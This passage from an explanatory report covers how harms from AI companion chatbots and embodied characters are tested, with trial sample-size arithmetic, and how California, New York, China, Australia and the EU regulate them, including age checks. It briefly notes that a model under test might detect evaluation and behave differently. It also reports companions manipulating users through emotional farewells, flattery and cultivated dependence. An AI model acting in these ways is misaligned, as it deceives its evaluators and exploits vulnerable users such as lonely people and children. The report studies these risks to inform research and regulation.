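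Simulated users let researchers explore dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk. Clinicians in SIM-VAIL rated 80 per cent of the exchanges they read as broadly plausible or better. But a simulated user can't lose sleep or stop seeing friends. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play their users partly because it rarely refused to continue, whereas a real person might get bored and leave. The model under test might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. SIM-VAIL found no sign of this, but ImpactBench could not rule it out.

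Test results for a model may not apply to an app that uses it. A developer can instruct the same model to be a strict tutor or a jealous girlfriend, and can add memory, a filter and notifications. Testing the finished app avoids this problem, but companies update their apps without announcing it, so the results may be out of date within months.

The largest gap in these tests is that they measure only what the AI writes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* distinguishes how people rely on an AI from the harm that results, and the tests measure neither. Wording probably matters, since people became more attached to an AI when researchers made it seek a relationship more strongly. But the replies that look worst are not always the ones that keep people longest. In the experiments on saying goodbye, people stayed longer when the character hinted that it had one more thing to say than when it begged,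 and a judge might well rate the hint as milder.

Researchers could test whether a score predicts harm by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots, one that scores high for avoiding dependence and one that scores low, and measuring the users' dependence after several months. If the two groups did not differ, the score would be a poor guide for parents or regulators.

### Testing a body with random assignment

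Deskmate, the program that adds an avatar to a commercial voice service, makes it practical to compare the same AI with and without a face. In the version for online studies, a participant opens a link and shares the browser tab running the voice service. The server then assigns them to a group at random, while keeping the groups about equal in size. The avatar appears only during the conversation, so everyone fills in the same questionnaires on the same screen.

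Deskmate records how long people use the service and how long the AI speaks, but not what anyone says. This protects privacy, but researchers who wanted to know whether people confide more in a visible character would have to ask participants for their chat histories. Participants also use their own accounts, which may differ in voice, memory and subscription. Random assignment should balance these differences between the groups, although a model update during the study would make the results harder to interpret. Hamada and Gu describe the online version as a prototype that still needs basic security.

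A randomized trial of a character that appears to stand beside the user would need a headset or mixed reality glasses. One group would only hear the character, while the other would also see it in the room. Participants should be people who already want a companion, and they should choose its persona before being randomly assigned to a group. Researchers could measure dependence, sleep and time spent with other people at the start, every month, and after the study ends.

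### How many people such a study needs

Suppose that a body increases dependence by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the study needs the effect to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives:

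*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people in each group

These are people who finish. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, only 37 per cent answered the second survey. At that rate, each group would need about 1,060 recruits, or 2,120 for a comparison of two groups. The numbers change quickly with the size of the effect:

| Effect (standard deviations) | Finishers per group | Recruits per group if 37% remain |
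|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | about 170 |
| 0.2 | 392 | about 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | about 4,240 |

Testing whether a body affects lonely people more than others takes even more participants. If half the participants were lonely, detecting a 0.2 difference in the effect between the two groups would require four times as many people to finish the study, or 3,136 in total.

Recruiting extra participants makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if people leave because the avatar unsettles them. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the companion and spend part of the budget on persuading them to answer. A paid study that did this might keep far more than 37 per cent of its participants.

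### Why a trial can miss rare harm

A trial large enough to detect a small average effect can still miss a serious harm that affects very few people. If a study of *n* people finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no cases when the true rate is *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

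In the four-week ChatGPT trial, 981 people finished. Even if none of them had a psychotic episode, the true rate over four weeks could still have been as high as 3/981, or about 0.31 per cent. On a service with 12 million monthly users, the size of Character.AI at its bankruptcy, that would be nearly 37,000 people. This is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a study would need about 30,000 people and no cases.

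A finding of no harm is informative only if the researchers checked every participant for it. Someone who goes into hospital in the third week is unlikely to complete the final questionnaire and may be recorded only as a dropout. When researchers find cases, they need a comparison group, because some people would have become ill without an AI companion.

### Trials with minors and patients

Excluding children and people with mental illness from a trial protects them during the trial, but they may later use the product at home even though no one has tested it on people like them.

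One solution is to test safeguards instead of risks. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use an AI companion and give a random half of them a version without affection scores or emotional goodbyes. Nobody would get a riskier product than the one they had chosen. This would show whether removing those features helps, but not whether having a companion is better than having none.

Researchers could first test a character on simulated users. A character that encourages a simulated teenager to harm herself should not be tested with real teenagers. Trials with people could start with adults, then include patients whose condition is stable, in short sessions with a clinician present. An independent committee could review the results as they arrive and stop the trial if one group is doing worse.

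Trials with minors normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. This is awkward when a teenager uses a companion to talk about things they hide from their parents. Before the study begins, the researchers would have to decide which disclosures they must report, such as a suicide plan, and tell the teenager what these are.

The end of a trial can harm participants, who may grieve for the character. Researchers should plan the ending as carefully as a company should plan the closure of a service, and follow up with anyone who is distressed.

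### Incident reports and company records

Reports of individual incidents can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) show how such reports can lead to better tests. They collected 18 documented cases, three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, they identified what the chatbot did and what followed, then had GPT-5 write variations with users of different ages, genders and incomes. In one case, a man became aggressive after changes to a chatbot he was attached to. In a variation, a chatbot encourages a teenager's anger at parents who limit screen time.

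The team turned the 18 cases into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four models. Of the replies it classified, the judge rated 37 per cent as likely to make matters worse. But it assessed each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed harm that comes from repetition.

The same method could work for embodied characters if reports included enough detail to design a test. A useful report would include the product and its version, the persona, the user's age range, and how long they had used the product. It would also include whether the character had a voice or a body, where it stood, and what happened before and after the incident.

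Incident reports cannot show how common a harm is. A famous product attracts more reports than an obscure one, and many users never report anything. Drug regulators have the same problem with side-effect reports, which they use to spot possible problems before other studies measure them.

Company records could supply some of the missing numbers, such as how many people use a character, for how long and in which version. If a company introduced an avatar gradually and chose at random who got it first, researchers could compare tens of thousands of people, enough to detect some rare harms. The records would show late-night use and attempts to quit, but researchers would need surveys or health records, with users' consent, to learn about sleep, friendships or illness.

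Any arrangement for sharing these records also has to protect the users, whose conversations may include things they have told nobody else. Researchers could run their analysis on the company's own systems and take away only combined results, or work with chat histories that users choose to donate. Outsiders cannot rely on the results if the company can decide which ones appear, so any agreement should guarantee, before the analysis begins, that the researchers have the right to publish.

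## Laws and age limits

New York, California, China and Australia now have rules that apply to AI companions, and the strictest American rules for minors start in 2027. Most of these rules depend on how a character talks, whatever body it has, so whether they cover a game character, toy or robot can depend on its memory and conversation. Their specific duties mostly concern words, warnings and time limits, not how close a character may stand or whether it may touch someone. Age checks are also weak on headsets and toys because they usually establish who owns the account, not who is using the device.

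| Rules | In force | What brings a service under them | Highest stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | Remembers users, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a personal dialogue | $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| Australia, online safety codes | 9 March 2026 | Can generate sexual, violent or self-harm material | A$49.5 million |
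| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Imitates a person in continuing emotional interaction | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| EU, AI Act | February 2025 (manipulation), August 2026 (disclosure) | Manipulates people, or interacts with them directly | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| New York, 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | Gives ongoing, adaptive replies to minors | $25,000 |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Same as SB 243 | $15,000 per affected child |

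### California

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users that refers them to a crisis service. They must also tell any user that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

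The state's second law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. By default, children under 18 will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's chatbots, and will get no push notifications. Chatbots will not carry memories between conversations, though operators with effective safeguards may turn memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults.

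Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. These include claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and suggesting that the child needs to come back often. The list covers much of what researchers found when they audited companion apps.

Press reports make California's law sound stricter than it is. An operator facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can connect the child directly to a helpline instead of alerting a parent, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed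 because of the conversations. The law also requires a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified chatbot, not annually as Xinhua reports in *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

Few specialist companion companies will have to undergo independent audits before 2032. The audits start in 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. *Counterfeit Companionship*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, cites a projection that the world's 337 revenue-earning companion apps would together bring in a little over $120 million in 2025. The audits will therefore apply at first mainly to large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

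The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors, and because the deletion has no delayed start, it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California statutes. The new duties begin on 1 July. Between those dates, neither the old three-hour reminders nor the new session limits would apply, although the crisis protocol for all users would remain.

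### New York

New York's 2025 law on AI companions covers users of every age. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) describes two main duties. A companion must be able to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service, and the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. It can be spoken, which matters for a toy or robot without a screen. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

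The 2026 law goes further by banning a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include outputs that suggest the AI is human, imply a personal relationship with the user, present personal opinions or emotional appeals, or flatter the user. A lawsuit by the attorney general could also lead to a chatbot being shut down and its data destroyed, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

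The wording may be hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear when ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal. For example, "Well done, you solved it!" might count as encouragement from a maths tutor but flattery from a companion. California's version prohibits only excessive praise that is disproportionate to the context, which gives developers somewhat clearer guidance.

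### China

For adults, China's measures restrict AI companions rather than ban them, though press accounts have described them both ways. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education if these don't involve such interaction.

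Providers must not cater excessively to users, induce dependence or damage their real relationships. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that the content is AI-generated and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use. If someone's life seems to be at risk, the provider must contact their guardian or emergency contact.

Minors cannot have virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. Any user whom the provider identifies as a minor gets a special mode with time limits. Parents can see usage summaries and block particular characters.

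Two provisions address problems that the American laws mostly don't. A provider must let users leave as soon as they ask and must not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving. It must also give notice before closing a service and let users copy their chat history. That would help people who are about to lose a companion, though the measures don't require anyone to keep the character running.

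The fines are small for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check these assessments before they list an app.

### Australia, the European Union and Washington

Australia regulates AI companions mainly through the material they can produce. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexually explicit material and content promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A service capable of producing such material may have to check users' ages. A companion that doesn't produce it could comply even if a lonely 14-year-old talked to it for six hours a day. The regulator has also used its powers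 to demand safety information from four companion providers, including Character.AI.

The EU's AI Act has no special category for AI companions. Article 5 prohibits manipulating or deceiving people, or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that materially distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that uses an emotional farewell to keep someone talking for another minute and a half would probably not break this rule, but one that did so every night to a sleepless child might. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, which it might be with a cartoon robot but not with a lifelike voice.

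European regulators can also use data protection law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age check.

The main federal law in force in the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, concerns data. It requires verifiable parental consent before an online service aimed at children collects personal information, including voice recordings, from anyone under 13. It covers connected toys but does not regulate how attached children become to them. Levy reported in late October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and make companies verify users' ages.

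Regulators have acted without a new federal statute. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the chatbots' effects on minors. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### A headset character, a toy and a robot

SB 243 exempts a bot in a video game, but only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game. A scripted shopkeeper qualifies. A shopkeeper that runs on a language model may not, because a player can tell it about a divorce and get an answer. The exemption depends on what the character can do, so a studio can't rely on most players talking to it only about the game.

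A character that loses the exemption counts as a companion only if it can also meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A character that forgets players once they leave probably doesn't qualify. But the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a bot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion, so a character built to sell bait could become one if it remembers its customers and their troubles.

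This exemption gives studios an incentive to make characters unable to respond to a player who mentions suicide, because that is the safest way to keep the exemption. A studio could still offer some help by having the game, rather than the character, display a fixed message with a helpline number.

SB 243's exemption for voice devices is also narrow. It covers a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, as long as it does not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A talking toy that tells a child it loves them would fail both conditions. The bill still lost some supporters over its exemptions for games and speakers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

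New York's 2025 law has no exemption for games or speakers, but its definition of a companion is harder to meet. It covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader for this reason.

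The table applies the definitions to six examples. A court could read the wording differently.

| Character | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset shopkeeper that discusses only the game and forgets players | No | No | No |
| Headset character that remembers players and asks about their feelings | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Toy that remembers a child and offers friendship, but never asks about feelings unprompted | Yes | No | Probably |
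| Robot that only takes household commands | No | No | No |
| Robot that remembers the family and asks about their day | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Robot pet that cannot talk | No | No | Probably not |

Owners mourned their AIBO dogs, but a robot like AIBO (last row) falls outside both American laws because their definitions are based on conversation and the robot has no language.

From 1 January 2027 until the end of 2030, a separate California rule bans making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). A toy means a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A plush dinosaur with a chatbot that remembers the child is therefore illegal to sell, but the same software in a "family assistant" robot may be legal if the robot is not made or marketed for children's play. A toy that answers trivia questions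 and forgets the child might also be legal. Families can keep the toys they already own.

China is addressing the virtual and physical bodies of AI characters through other rules. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes draft rules for digital humans, which would cover virtual figures, and standards for humanoid robots, which deal with physical safety and responsibility. In Europe, a new toy regulation will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from August 2030.

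### Companies' own age rules

Companies let children use headsets at a much younger age than they let them talk to generative characters. The minimum age is 10 for Meta's headsets, 12 for Sony's PlayStation VR2 and 13 for Apple's Vision Pro. Meta's generative NPCs launched only for adults in the United States. Meta's *How children and teens may interact with artificial intelligence in Worlds* states that each world's information page shows whether it has AI features, but this helps only if a parent checks the page before the child enters.

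Meta has also changed its rules for the characters on Instagram and its other apps. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to block individual characters, turn off private chats with all of them, and see the topics their teenagers discussed. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, the company said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant. The suspension applies to anyone who gives a teenage birthday and to users who say they are adults but whom Meta's software flags as probably younger.

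App store ratings are a weaker barrier, partly because they depend heavily on what developers declare about their content. Public Citizen notes that Apple's store rated Character.AI suitable from age 12 while Sewell Setzer, whose mother brought the Garcia case, was using it. Google's store rated Lovey Dovey, a companion app that advertises "exciting romantic chats", for teenagers. Apple has since replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+. The finer steps help parents, but ratings based on sex, violence and language can still be too low for an app whose main risk is that a child can't stop using it.

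### How companies check age

The simplest check is to ask for a date of birth. It costs nothing and collects little data, but a 13-year-old can type a different year. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which starts in January 2027, whoever sets up an account on a device enters the user's age, and the operating system passes an age bracket to apps. A parent who sets up the device has less reason to lie than a child does, but the system still relies on the age they enter.

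Age estimation relies on a person's face or online behaviour. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute, the best software misjudged age from a photograph by 3.1 years on average. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years, and about 30 per cent of people who have just turned 16 would pass as 18 or over.

A company can reduce these mistakes by requiring that people look at least 25. Only about 1 per cent of 16-year-olds would pass, but the software would also stop 78 per cent of 22-year-olds, who would have to prove their age in another way. Real error rates vary with the software, the photograph and the demographic group, and some specialised products do better with teenagers. Mosseri and Wang give no error rate for Meta's method.

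Identity documents give an exact age, but they cannot show that the user is the person pictured unless the company also compares faces. Checking them also creates a record linking someone's legal name to an intimate service. New York's 2026 law will require companies to offer at least one way to check age without government identification and to delete the age data afterward, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

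Parental consent can be given through a signed form, a card payment or a linked account. These methods show that an adult agreed, but not always that the adult is the child's parent.

### When several people share the device

All these checks work only if the person who passed is the one now talking. A mother may verify her age and later hand the headset to her nine-year-old. The account remains an adult's, so the character may flirt with the child. A camera can't easily estimate the age of a face that a headset covers. The headset could check the wearer's iris at the start of each session, as the Vision Pro can when it unlocks, but the family would have to register every user and trust the maker with biometric data.

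The phone app account for a toy usually belongs to a parent, while almost everyone who talks to the toy is a child. Knowing the user's age is even harder with a household robot, because a grandfather, a teenager and a visiting toddler may all speak to it within a minute. The robot could try to tell their voices apart, but it would have to record and analyse everyone in the room.

Adam's Law lets an operator give every user the children's protections instead of determining ages, which is simpler. The operator may relax the default time and memory limits only when it actually knows that the user isn't a child. This suits toys and family robots, because a mistake inconveniences an adult instead of leaving a child unprotected. It suits companion apps for adults less well, because the children's protections rule out romance.

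### Bans, graded features and the case against restriction

Public Citizen considers all AI companions unsafe for children and adolescents. It argues that companies profit from long conversations and personal disclosures, so they have little reason to fix the features that cause overuse. It also argues that loneliness prompts people to seek company, so an app that soothes the feeling may leave the isolation in place. The second argument is plausible but poorly tested, and the three-week Replika trial found no measurable effect on adults' relationships. A temporary ban needs less evidence to justify it. Supporters of California's toy ban want time to write safety standards before the toys reach children, as Ted Lempert of the group Children Now said in a California State Senate press release.

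Restricting features by age fits the research on child development better than banning minors outright, and it keeps useful tools available. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill restricting minors' access to AI companions because he feared it would amount to a total ban. A year later he signed Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported. However, nobody has shown that the chosen limits on features work.

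Some opponents object mainly to broad wording. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of New York's 2026 law would have covered homework tutors, accessibility tools and voice assistants. The final version targets AI companions instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar objection to California's new social media law, which it said would cut young people off from essential information.

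The more personal objection is that taking AI companions away could make some people with little other company lonelier. After China's measures took effect, a therapist argued in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* that such contact has value. Evidence that companions briefly relieve loneliness supports the objection, as does the grief that followed earlier withdrawals, but neither shows that long-term users would be worse off without a companion. The objection is strongest against a sudden ban that removes an existing companion and offers nothing in its place. It is much weaker against rules on affection scores, farewells that press users to stay, or late-night notifications, because a lonely person can lose those features and still have the companion to talk to.
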